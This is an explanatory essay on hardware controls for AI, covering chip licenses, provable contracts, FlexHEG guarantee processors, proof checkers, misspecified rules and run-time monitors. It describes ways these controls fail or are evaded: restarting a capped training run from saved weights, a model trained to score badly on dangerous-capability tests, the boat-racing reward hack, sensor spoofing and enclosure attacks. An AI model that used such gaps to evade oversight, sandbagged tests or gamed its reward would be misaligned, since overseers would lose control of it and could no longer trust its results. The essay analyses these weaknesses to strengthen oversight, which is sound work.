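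By December 9, the House's final version of the annual defense bill included the Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Act would require much less control than a PAL provides. *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, a page by supporters of the bill, quotes a clause under which the Act requires no mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". An operating license that can shut a chip down would surely count as such a mechanism. The law would therefore help officials find a smuggled chip, but the chip would keep working in the meantime.

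### What permission checks do well

Detection alone would be a large improvement on current enforcement, which relies mainly on a list of banned buyers. CNAS points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to expose one and add it to the list. With location checks, officials could notice within days that a chip had moved or stopped replying. With licenses, the shell company would also have to keep renewing with the issuer, and each renewal would be another chance to catch it.

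These controls could also make trade easier for honest buyers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a government that worries about smuggling through third countries. If the government can't tell where chips end up, it might restrict sales to all of those countries. With reliable location reports, companies could keep selling there, and the government could act against the chips that were diverted.

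All of this assumes that the hardware can withstand tampering by its owner. Most commercial security features do not have to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory, and CNAS says existing designs would need hardening before being relied on for that. It suggests starting with chips that visibly show when someone has tampered with them, backed by occasional inspections.

### One licensed chip, two jobs

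Suppose a security company in Malaysia runs an AI model on a licensed chip. A safety rule allows the model to probe a computer system for weaknesses only if the system's owner has agreed. In the morning, the company uses the model to probe the network of a client bank that agreed to the test. In the afternoon, an employee uses the same model to break into a hospital's network and copy patient records. Each job takes 10¹⁸ operations, or about 17 minutes.

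| Check | Job for the bank | Attack on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| License signature | Genuine | Genuine |
| Chip named in the license | Matches | Matches |
| Operations left | Enough | Enough |
| Firmware | Approved and current | Approved and current |
| Location | Malaysia, permitted | Malaysia, permitted |
| Safety rule | Complies | Violates it |

The license rule gives the same result for both jobs because it uses only the license, the signature, the public key and the chip's own records, not the job itself. The meter measures only a job's size, and these two are the same size. A full 30-day license would cover about 2,600 such attacks. If the issuer found out about the first one, it could refuse the next renewal, but the chip would keep working until the current license ran out.

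Issuers could narrow permissions. CNAS describes a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would keep a buyer from combining them to train a very powerful model. That limit would not distinguish the bank job from the hospital attack, since each runs on one chip. FlexHEG, a proposed secure processor enclosed with the chip, would go further by enforcing rules on the work the chip does.

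Another advantage of a license check that doesn't inspect the chip's work is that it cannot leak that work. A hospital using AI on its own patient records, for example, would not want a license issuer to read them. CNAS presents licensing as a way to control chips without secretly monitoring their users.

### When nobody gives the forbidden instruction

In the hospital example, a person gives the forbidden instruction. A model could also break the rule while doing a permitted job. Suppose the company sets only the morning's task, but gives the model an out-of-date list of the bank's network addresses. One of the addresses now belongs to the hospital, so the model breaks in there.

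The company is entitled to use its chip and has authorized a test of the bank, but nobody has authorized an attack on the hospital. The chip would still pass the license, firmware and location checks before, during and after the attack.

Other permission checks might help. If the company's network allowed connections only to machines that the bank had just confirmed as its own, the model could not reach the hospital, whatever was on the company's list. The example therefore shows a problem with relying on permission to run a chip, not with access controls in general. A compliance check would also have difficulty here, because to apply the rule that a system's owner must have agreed, it would need correct information about who owned each system, and the company's list was wrong.

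### Signers who could not see what they were signing

A cryptocurrency theft shows that people can also give genuine approval to something they do not understand. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

Bybit required several people to sign before cryptocurrency could leave the wallet that the thieves emptied. Ben Zhou, its chief executive, said on the day of the theft that the signers' screens had shown a transfer to the correct address. The message they signed instead changed the rules that controlled the wallet, which let the thieves empty it. The transaction passed because the right people had signed it.

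This differs from the license example, where the check never receives the job. Here the signatures covered the full transaction, but the signers relied on a false description of it. More signers would not have helped if they had all looked at the same false display. A separate device that decoded the message could have shown them that they were about to hand over control of the store.

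## Hardware that checks whether an action meets a safety specification

A chip would have to examine the job itself to distinguish the bank's security test from the attack on the hospital. It would need a written rule to compare the job with and, for many of the rules people care about, a way to work out what the job will do.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general plan for such checks. They want powerful AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees, much as aircraft and nuclear power plants have to meet strict safety standards. Each guarantee has three parts:

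- The safety specification, *S*, states precisely which actions or outcomes are acceptable.
- The world model, *W*, is a formal description of the surroundings, used to predict what an action will do.
- The verifier tests whether an action satisfies *S* according to *W*, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

Some rules need very little world model. A program can enforce "never print a credit card number" by reading the chatbot's output before the user sees it. To enforce "never give advice that gets someone hurt," the verifier needs a description of how advice can lead to injury, because the harm happens later and somewhere else. Checking a launch code or chip license is like checking for a credit card number, since the device already has everything it needs to compare.

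A world model only has to describe what matters to the rule. It can also cover things nobody can predict exactly, such as what a person will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could include a range of possible behavior and the verifier could require safety in every case. Suppose a warehouse robot works near people. The model might assume that a worker can walk in any direction at up to 2 meters a second, and the robot could then move only if it would avoid the worker whichever way they went. This is safe as long as nobody runs, but it makes the robot slow.

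The guarantee can be a proof that the chance of breaking the rule is very low, such as below one in a million, rather than zero. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with informal testing at level 1 and a proven limit on the chance of failure at level 9. They don't think testing alone is enough for dangerous systems, because testers can miss a serious flaw. They note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

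### Programs that carry their own proofs

The idea of demanding a proof from someone you don't trust comes from computer security in the 1990s. An operating system's kernel, its core program, sometimes has to run code written by an outsider. It can accept only code that a trusted person has signed, but Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, called this weak because of its "dependency on personal authority". Trusted people make mistakes, and some act maliciously, so signing has the same limit as a PAL.

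Under proof-carrying code, the computer that will run the program (the host) publishes a safety policy, such as a list of which parts of memory a program may read. It then works like this:

1. The programmer writes the code and produces a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
2. The host works out, from the code it has received, the exact statement that needs proving. It then checks that the proof establishes that statement.
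3. If the proof passes, the host runs the code as often as it likes without checking it again.

The second step stops an attacker from attaching a valid proof about a harmless program to a harmful one. The host derives the statement to be proved from the code it receives, so a proof about another program usually won't fit. If an attacker alters the code on its way to the host and the proof still fits, the altered code also obeys the policy. The host therefore doesn't need to check a signature or know who wrote the program.

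Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried this on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic. The host needed 1 to 3 milliseconds to check each proof. After that the filters ran at full speed and were faster than filters built with rival methods, some of which keep checking the code while it runs. Producing a proof took much longer, 5 to 10 seconds according to Lee (1996), when the proving software needed no help. Sometimes the software could not finish a proof until a programmer added a new fact about arithmetic.

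A proof of this kind shows only that the code obeys the policy. One of Necula's examples is a short program that adds the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the program reads only memory it is allowed to read and that, if it finishes, the result is a whole number. A program that returned zero for every list would also pass, because the policy doesn't require the result to be the correct sum.

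### A provable contract, step by step

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend this from programs to physical actions. They would build provable contracts into devices such as drones, DNA synthesizers and the GPUs that run AI, so that the hardware checks each action before it happens. For a device under the control of an AI system, the steps would be:

1. People write *S* and *W* and install them in the device, along with a proof checker, a small program or circuit that accepts an argument only if every step follows from stated premises by fixed rules.
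2. The AI proposes an action *a* and supplies a proof *p*.
3. The checker goes through *p* line by line. Each line has to be a premise from *W*, a current sensor reading, or a consequence of earlier lines, and the last line has to state that *a* satisfies *S*.
4. If *p* passes, the device carries out *a*. If not, it does nothing or falls back on an action already known to be safe.

The checker's rule is:

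> Accept (*a*, *p*) if *p* is a valid proof that *a* satisfies *S*, given *W*. Otherwise reject.

Unlike the rule for authenticating a launch order, this rule contains no secret and doesn't refer to the sender's identity. It also uses a description of the world, *W*, which can be wrong.

The device must also carry out exactly the action it checked. If the checker examined one command and the motors received a different one, a contract would fail much as Bybit's approval process did. Even if the commands match, a proof that relies on a sensor reading may no longer hold a few seconds later.

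A contract that checks each action requires a proof only about that action, so nobody has to understand the AI that suggested it. Modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and proving things about them is extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro would eventually like to replace the most powerful networks with ordinary code that carries a proof of its own safety. This is a much more ambitious project, which they admit is controversial, and checking individual actions doesn't depend on it.

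### A drone near a boundary

Suppose an AI system is flying a delivery drone near an airport, and the specification is that the drone must never cross the airport boundary. The drone is heading straight for the boundary at 20 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. The device checks a new command every 0.3 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, so up to 0.5 seconds can pass between the device approving a command and the drone starting to slow down.

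Let *v* be the speed, *t* the delay and *b* the braking rate. The distance the drone needs in order to stop is:

> *d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *b*)

The drone covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 meters during the delay. It then takes 4 seconds to brake from 20 meters a second to a stop, averaging 10 meters a second, so it covers another 40 meters. So *d* = 10 + 40 = 50 meters.

If the AI commands the drone to continue when it is 60 meters from the boundary, there is a valid proof that the drone can still stop with 10 meters to spare. At 45 meters there is no such proof, because in the worst case the drone would end up 5 meters past the boundary. The device therefore rejects the command and brakes immediately. Without the wait for the next check, the drone needs only 4 + 40 = 44 meters to stop, so it stops 1 meter before the boundary.

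A signature does not affect this calculation. The table compares the calculation with a check that looks only for a valid signature from the drone's operator.

| Distance from boundary | Operator's signature | Signature check | Compliance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Valid | Continues | Continues |
| 60 m | Missing | Stops | Continues |
| 45 m | Valid | Continues | Stops |
| 45 m | Missing | Stops | Stops |

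The compliance check lets a thief fly the drone anywhere outside the airport. Most operators would want both checks, and nothing prevents a designer from combining them. If *s* is the operator's authenticator, the rule becomes:

> Accept (*a*, *p*, *s*) if *p* is a valid proof that *a* satisfies *S*, given *W*, and *s* = *T*(*k*, *a*). Otherwise reject.

Now only the command in the top row gets through.

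The drone's world model consists of the formula, the delay, the braking rate, and the sensor readings for speed and position. Some of these could change in flight. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch the car to a backup action if they don't. A similar monitor might detect that the drone was braking at only 4 meters per second squared. The stopping distance would then be 10 + 50 = 60 meters, and the device could start braking earlier from then on.

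In this example the device could do the arithmetic itself, so it doesn't need the AI's proof. A proof becomes useful when the reasoning is too long for the device to do. Suppose the drone has to cross a city with 20 other aircraft nearby, any of which might turn. The AI could spend minutes finding a route and proving that no combination of turns leads to a collision. The device would only have to check the proof.

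### Signatures and launch conditions

Tegmark and Omohundro include cryptographic signatures among the things a contract can check, so a lock that tests only a launch code could meet their definition of a provable contract if it provably worked. This would be a real engineering gain, since the owner would know that the lock had no hidden bypass. But the specification would be "do not arm without the right code", and the president's order to strike the refugee camp would satisfy it. Whether a provable contract checks more than authority depends on its specification.

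Some of their own examples only check who is giving a command. One is a computer that is provably impossible to get into without valid credentials. They also cite the disputed story of the "00000000" launch code, but the fix for a useless code is a proper one, which still checks authority.

Their proposal for nuclear weapons may go further. They write that military personnel now carry out launch rules set out in complex classified manuals, and they worry that an advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail those people. They would rather have contracts in secure hardware, "with precisely specified conditions enabling each possible action".

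They don't list the conditions. A condition such as "two officials have signed and radar has detected an incoming missile" would be fairly easy to write down, but if hardware with that rule replaced the officers, it would also remove the only legal check at the moment of launch. To replace that check, the specification would have to define excessive harm to civilians, and the world model would need an up-to-date estimate of who was near the target.

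A cruder rule might still be useful. For example, the hardware could block a weapon's release unless a satellite analysis from the past 24 hours showed fewer than 1,000 people within 5 kilometers of the target. This rule would have stopped the strike on the camp of 30,000 refugees. It would also block some lawful strikes, and it would work only if the analysis was right. It would check compliance far more than anything in the present launch chain does, but it would not test whether a strike was lawful.

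### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

It makes sense to let a possibly dangerous AI try to prove that its own actions meet the safety specification, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For example, it is easier to check that 83 times 97 is 8,051 than to find those two factors.

The gap between finding a proof and checking it grows quickly with the proof's length. If each step of a 20-step proof offers ten possible moves, a blind search might have to try 10²⁰ sequences, while a checker given the right sequence has to look at only 20 steps. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal proofs, that is only 300 lines long. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

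A clever prover can shorten its search by looking for a halfway point, proving that, and continuing from there. With two choices at each step, a 40-step proof has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences, but two 20-step proofs have only about 2 million between them. AI can help find a good halfway point, which takes something like insight. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems, and in 2022 a system from Meta reached 82.6%. AI has become far better at finding proofs since then.

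The checker's result does not depend on how the AI found the proof or on the AI's goals. A correct checker will reject every bad proof, even if a hostile AI submits a million of them. For the same reason, Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proofs but not the checker. A hostile AI could still choose the worst action the specification allows, so the specification has to rule out everything that people could not tolerate.

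They also argue that proof is the only route to guaranteed safety against a superintelligent opponent. Their argument starts from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, but a simple version needs only the fact that a computer has finitely many states. If no state it can reach breaks a safety rule, a complete list of those states would prove it. So if no proof exists, there is some way to break the rule, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

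This is correct in principle but less helpful in practice. A device with just 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, far too many to list. Shorter proofs often exist, but not always, and a provable contract would have to reject a safe system if nobody could find a proof of manageable length. The argument also covers only a mathematical model of the computer, and an attacker with a soldering iron can change the hardware in ways the model leaves out.

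### FlexHEG and rules about the computation itself

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) mostly checks facts about a computation rather than predictions about the outside world. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

A sealed enclosure would hold an AI chip, its memory and a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor, which would sit between the AI chip and everything outside. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favors a version in which all data and instructions have to pass through a component called an interlock. The designers then don't have to trust the AI chip or know much about how it works. An earlier design, proposed in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne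 and colleagues, 2024), would block any instruction that the guarantee processor had not marked as permitted.

Depending on how engineers connect it, the guarantee processor could observe:

- the instructions going to the AI chip;
- the contents of its memory;
- the traffic between it and other chips;
- its internal counts of operations;
- its use of electric power.

Using several of these together makes cheating harder, because a developer who faked the operation count would also need a plausible matching power reading.

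A government might, for example, want to forbid AI training runs above a limit such as 10²⁶ operations, because the number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be. This limit is hard for hardware to check because large runs use many thousands of chips, each doing only a tiny share of the work.

Petrie and Aarne would have each guarantee processor keep a log with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed to its data. Whenever a chip sends data to another, the log goes with it. The receiving processor merges the two logs and keeps the higher number for each chip. Here is an example with two chips:

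| Step | Log afterward | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B | A: 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chip B does 1,000 more and sends the result back | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Chip A merges the log it receives with its own | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 |

With only a running total, chip A would have added the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and reached 5,000, counting its own work twice. If the cap were 2,500, chip B's processor would stop the work after 500 operations. The logs are small enough to be practical, since one covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes and the chips routinely exchange gigabytes of data.

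The obvious way to cheat is to stop just below the cap, save the half-trained model elsewhere, and reload it later disguised as ordinary training data, so that the count restarts from zero. To prevent this, the processor could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or there was evidence that it had existed three months earlier. Using 10²⁷ operations under a cap of 10²⁶ would take ten runs, and the three-month waits between them would add more than two years.

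The processor can enforce the cap just by counting the work the chips have done, without predicting what the trained model will do. Several other rules that Petrie and colleagues discuss also don't require this prediction, but the rule from the hospital example does.

| Rule | What the processor would need | Must it predict consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Operation counts from every chip involved | No |
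| Train on no more than a set amount of data | A count of the data coming in | No |
| Send a trained model only to approved chips | The identity of the receiving chip | No |
| Stop training if the model scores too high on a test of dangerous skills | The test and the score | No, although the test's designers have to |
| Never break into a computer without its owner's consent | The owner's identity and decision | Yes, and it needs facts from outside the chip |

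A processor can enforce the third rule by encrypting the model so that only an approved chip can decrypt it. Petrie and colleagues warn that developers might get around the fourth rule by training a model to do badly on the test, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem.

The cap does not prevent the attack on the hospital, which took 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of the limit, and trained no model. Petrie and colleagues give a similar example. A chip searching a computer system for weaknesses does the same work whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them, so the device cannot distinguish between the two uses.

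Partly for this reason, they think fully automatic checks on the chip are unlikely to be feasible, at least for the rules governments would care about most. Malicious intent is not a technical property of a computation, and many kinds of safety still lack a definition precise enough for a machine to test. They therefore give equal weight to using the device to provide evidence about computations. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without revealing anything else about it, and people could combine this with inspections and other intelligence.

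### Declaring the work in advance

One version of FlexHEG comes closer to proof-carrying code. The developer gives the processor a complete description of the computation before it starts, listing each mathematical operation and each transfer of data. The processor checks the description against the rules, and then makes sure that the chip follows the description.

This makes the developer responsible for explaining what a program does. No general method can work out how every possible program will behave, but the host doesn't need one, because it can reject any program that comes without an explanation. It will also reject some harmless programs this way. Petrie and Aarne note that a description written in advance doesn't suit some modern AI models, because where they send their data is determined as they run. The developer would have to declare each operation as it happened.

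The processor also has to catch a chip that does something other than the declared work. It is far too slow to repeat everything, but it can repeat a random sample. Suppose it recalculates one result in every 192, and a developer falsifies 1,000 results. The chance that it misses all of them is:

> (191/192)^1,000 ≈ 0.5%

Sampling would almost certainly miss a single falsified result, but one is rarely enough to hide a forbidden training run, so sampling works well against large-scale cheating.

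All this would use some of the chip's capacity. Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that encrypting the fast links between chips would take about 3% of the computing power of an H100, a leading NVIDIA chip when they wrote, and that encrypting all traffic to and from the chip's main memory would take about 11%. They suggest that companies might normally accept a 1% to 2% increase in cost, and perhaps 5% if regulators required it. On those figures, encrypting the links might be acceptable under regulation, but encrypting the memory traffic looks too expensive without special-purpose circuits.

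The timetable was also optimistic. The 2025 design goals called for large-scale deployment by 2027. Yet Petrie and Aarne themselves estimate that chips with the hardware built in would displace older ones in advanced AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started on them. Earlier deployment would have to rely on hardware added to existing chips. They consider the network card the most promising candidate, since it already handles traffic between servers and data center owners can replace it. A modified card would be easier to install than a new chip, but also easier for an attacker to remove.

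### What the owner still has to trust

If a proof is valid, the device's owner does not need to trust whoever wrote it, but still has to trust the checker, the hardware and the premises.

The checker is the easiest of these to trust. An expert can read a 300-line checker in an afternoon, and different teams can write their own versions and compare the results. Necula made a similar point about proof-carrying code, where the host has to trust only a simple checking algorithm and its own safety policy.

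Securing the hardware is more difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips running them. The proofs covered the software and assumed that the memory would store what the software wrote to it. For AI chips, a sealed enclosure could detect a break-in with a fine mesh of wires in its walls, then erase the secret keys or destroy the chip with a surge of voltage. But the most powerful chips give off as much as 1,200 watts, and an enclosure that lets out that much heat tends to have gaps for an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne think that a nation-state could probably defeat the best enclosures available when they wrote, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

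Tegmark and Omohundro recognize that an enemy could deliberately trigger an enclosure designed to destroy its contents. In a data center, a saboteur could destroy thousands of expensive chips without getting past the first layer of wire.

The hardware also includes sensors, and the drone's proof depends on accurate position data from them. Someone who transmits false satellite navigation signals could make the drone appear 200 meters from the boundary when it is 20 meters away. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing readings from several sensors. It would be harder to falsify the readings of both a camera and a radar than those of a satellite receiver alone, unless the same method worked on both.

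The premises are the hardest to check because logic alone cannot show that they are true. If the map in the drone's world model puts the airport boundary 100 meters too far back, the AI can write a valid proof, the checker can correctly accept it, and the drone will still fly into the airport.

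## Where specifications and models of the world fall short

A proof checker can work correctly and still approve a harmful action. The written rule may not match what its authors intended, or the world model may contain a mistake, such as the misplaced airport boundary. A device may also approve a series of steps that are each allowed but together do something the rule was meant to prevent.

### Rules that miss their purpose

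Lawyers have long dealt with rules that miss their purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that lawmakers often can't measure what they care about, so they regulate a proxy that is easier to measure. A rule is misspecified when its proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose.

The article takes the term from AI research. A famous example comes from a boat-racing video game. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to win the race, but they rewarded it for scoring points. The program never finished the race because it scored more by driving in tight circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire.

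A proxy can miss cases it should cover and include cases it shouldn't. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer compared the rule "Speed Limit 55" with the rule "drive safely". A driver doing 50 on an icy road obeys the speed limit but is not driving safely, so the limit is underinclusive. It is also overinclusive, because it forbids driving at 60 on an empty, dry highway. The limit is still the better rule for most purposes, since every driver knows what it requires and the police can measure compliance.

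When a rule covers less than it was meant to, people have an incentive to exploit the gap. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union soon proved to be planning a missile that would enter an orbital path but come down on its target before completing a full circle. The missile would therefore never be "in orbit", although it could approach the United States from space and avoid the radars that watched for an attack. A device that checked whether a weapon had completed an orbit would have passed all of these missiles. In 1979, the Soviets agreed to a ban that covered them.

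A proxy that works at first can also go out of date. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million operations a second, because a hostile country might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that by the end of 2000 the government had raised the limit to 85 billion, more than 400 times the original. By then, buyers could also link many cheap computers into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers. The government kept using the measure until 2006.

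The cap on AI training runs described earlier has the same weakness. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for reporting. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If better methods every year halved the number of operations needed, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years. That is far below the cap, so the guarantee processors would allow the training run even if they counted every operation correctly.

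*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends reviewing such rules often, updating them quickly, and stating their purpose in the text. A stated purpose helps a judge much more than it would help a proof checker. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer "without authorization". Read literally, that could cover sharing a password with a spouse, or looking at social media at work if the employer forbids it. Prosecutors charged several people under the broad reading before courts narrowed the law. A device that enforced the literal text would have kept blocking all of this until somebody rewrote its rule.

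### Why "lawful" and "harmless" are not like a speed limit

A car can measure its own speed, but there is no comparable measure of whether a nuclear strike is lawful. A speed limit also suits enforcement by a machine because driving more slowly is usually safer, and a wrong limit normally delays a driver by only a few minutes.

The number of civilians near the target is probably the best simple proxy. But the rule that blocks a strike unless fewer than 1,000 people are within 5 kilometers would permit a strike meant to kill the 900 people in a village. It would also forbid a strike on a missile about to destroy a city of 2 million if 1,100 people lived near the launcher. Lowering the limit to 500 would stop the first strike but block more lawful ones, and raising it enough to permit the second would also permit more unlawful ones. No limit gets both cases right, because whether a strike is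 lawful also depends on its purpose and on whether the military gain justifies the harm.

"Harmless" is even harder to define. Surgery carries a risk of death, so an AI system that could never recommend anything risky could never recommend an operation. A rule against doing more harm than good would require the system to compare different people's gains and losses, and someone would have to decide how far into the future to count them. A device that only checks proposed actions also can't prevent harm caused by inaction, such as when an AI system monitoring a hospital patient fails to raise an alarm.

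People usually have their own reasons to avoid pushing a rule to its limit. A driver who obeys the speed limit also wants to avoid a crash. An AI system that searches for the highest-scoring action within the rules may have no such reason, as the boat race showed, and a capable one will search more thoroughly than the people who wrote the rules. The essay *can we rely on law* says that eliminating legal loopholes is probably impossible. Lawmakers can spend longer drafting a statute and amend it when people find a way around it, but the essay describes existing remedies as leaky and slow, and likely to get worse if AI speeds up the legal system.

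*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explores how legal rules, principles and methods could guide the design of AI systems. Legal methods include ways to interpret a rule in cases its drafters did not foresee, which a fixed specification lacks. The paper leaves open which laws an AI system should follow, how it should interpret them and how anyone would test its compliance. Provable contracts were also supposed to make it unnecessary to trust an AI system's judgment. But a 300-line proof checker cannot interpret a vague statute, so an AI system would have to do it, and people would have to trust its interpretation.

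### A valid proof about the wrong drone

The world model can be wrong even if the rule is exactly right. The delivery drone in the earlier example needed 50 meters to stop from 20 meters per second, on the premise that it could brake at 5 meters per second squared. Suppose it is carrying an unusually heavy parcel and can really brake at only 3. Its true stopping distance is:

> *d* = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 3) ≈ 77 meters

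At 60 meters from the airport boundary, the AI system proposes to continue and supplies a proof that the drone can still stop in time. The proof is valid, and the device accepts it. It accepts another at 54 meters. At 48 meters no proof is possible, so the device applies the brakes. When they take hold, the drone is 44 meters from the boundary and needs 67 meters to stop. It crosses the boundary at about 12 meters per second and stops 23 meters inside the airport.

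The proof showed only that the drone will stop in time if it brakes at 5 meters per second squared. That statement is still true after the drone has crossed the boundary.

A monitor that compares the drone's braking rate with the model would help only if it measured that rate early enough. If the drone first brakes hard near the boundary, the monitor will detect the mistake too late to stop it from crossing. The operator could test the brakes after takeoff, which would catch the heavy parcel but not ice that formed later. Alternatively, the designers could assume weaker brakes from the start.

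| Braking rate in the world model (m/s²) | Distance at which the device stops approving full speed | Result if the true rate is 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 m | Crosses the boundary |
| 4 | 60 m | Crosses the boundary |
| 3 | 77 m | Stops in time |
| 2 | 110 m | Stops in time |
| 1 | 210 m | Stops in time |

Cautious assumptions make the drone safer but keep it farther from places it is allowed to go, which may be a reasonable trade-off for a drone. Designers can test the brakes a thousand times, find the worst result and add a margin, but they can't do this for a premise such as "the enemy is about to attack".

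### Warnings of attacks that never came

A provable contract for nuclear weapons might include the premise that sensors have detected an incoming missile. The United States has sometimes got this wrong, despite decades of practice in establishing it.

In the early hours of November 9, 1979, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles at the United States. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the account by Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A second call raised the number of missiles to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches.

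By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, which left without the president. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, it took about six minutes to establish that satellite data did not confirm an attack. Even that quick check would have used up most or all of the president's time to decide.

According to the National Security Archive, software for testing the computers simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the regular warning display. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that a technician put a training tape into a live computer by mistake, a distortion, though the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats it. The head of the warning command later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce exactly how the error had happened, so the experts could not fully explain the false premise even with months to study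 it.

More false alerts followed in 1980. The warning computers regularly sent messages reporting how many missiles the sensors had detected, normally "000". In June some of the zeros turned into twos, so the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a faulty 46-cent chip and the design of the messages. The same computer fed Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command center, so two officers comparing their screens could have confirmed an attack that was not happening. The commanders stood down because the sensors themselves showed nothing unusual.

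The best protection against false alarms is to compare sensors that work in different ways. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while radars detect radio waves reflected from objects, so different things mislead them. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. An infrared satellite would not have made that mistake. But in September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm. He had to decide before radar could check it, because real missiles would still have been below the horizon. He relied partly on his belief that the Americans would not start a war with only five missiles.

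Some invented numbers show how much a second sensor helps. Suppose each sensor detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and the false alarms are independent. Let *p* be the chance of an attack tonight before anyone looks at a sensor. If *n* sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is:

> *p* × 0.99ⁿ / (*p* × 0.99ⁿ + (1 − *p*) × 0.001ⁿ)

| Sensors reporting an attack | Quiet night (*p* = 1 in 100,000) | Severe crisis (*p* = 1 in 100) |
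|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 91% |
| Two | 91% | 99.99% |

A single warning is almost certainly false on a quiet night, but the same warning from the same sensor is probably real in a crisis. The difference comes entirely from *p*, the probability of an attack before the warning arrives. No sensor measures *p*, so someone has to estimate it from politics, as Petrov did when he thought about what the Americans would do. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the archive cites, similarly says that officials might have reacted more dangerously in 1979 and 1980 if relations with Moscow had been worse.

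A device that required confirmation from both kinds of sensor would have rejected all of these false warnings, which is a good reason to include that requirement in any rule about retaliation. But detecting missiles in the air is relatively simple, and governments have built expensive satellites and radars to do it. Commanders have no comparable network for finding out how many refugees are sleeping near a target on a given night, or what military advantage a strike would bring.

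### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Rules can also fail when a device checks each action separately. Suppose an AI office assistant may read confidential files and may send e-mails, but must not send anything after reading a file, because the e-mail could reveal the contents. The device would approve an e-mail sent after the assistant had read a file, because reading and sending are each allowed on their own.

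A little memory solves this problem. The device stores a single number, *r*, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the assistant reads a file. If *r* is 1, the device blocks every attempt to send. The assistant can send a greeting before it reads a file, but it can't send a summary afterward.

This example comes from the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, who worked out in 2000 which rules a run-time monitor can enforce. A run-time monitor watches a system's steps and stops the system before it breaks a rule. It sees what the system has done so far, but not what it will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if it meets these conditions:

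- the monitor can judge each run of the system by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs;
- every violation happens at some definite point in the run;
- nothing the system does afterward can undo the violation.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, a narrower idea than safety in the everyday sense. Examples are "never send after reading a file" and "never cross the airport boundary". A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a service, because stopping the system does not stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory to deal with actions that a monitor can see but not prevent.

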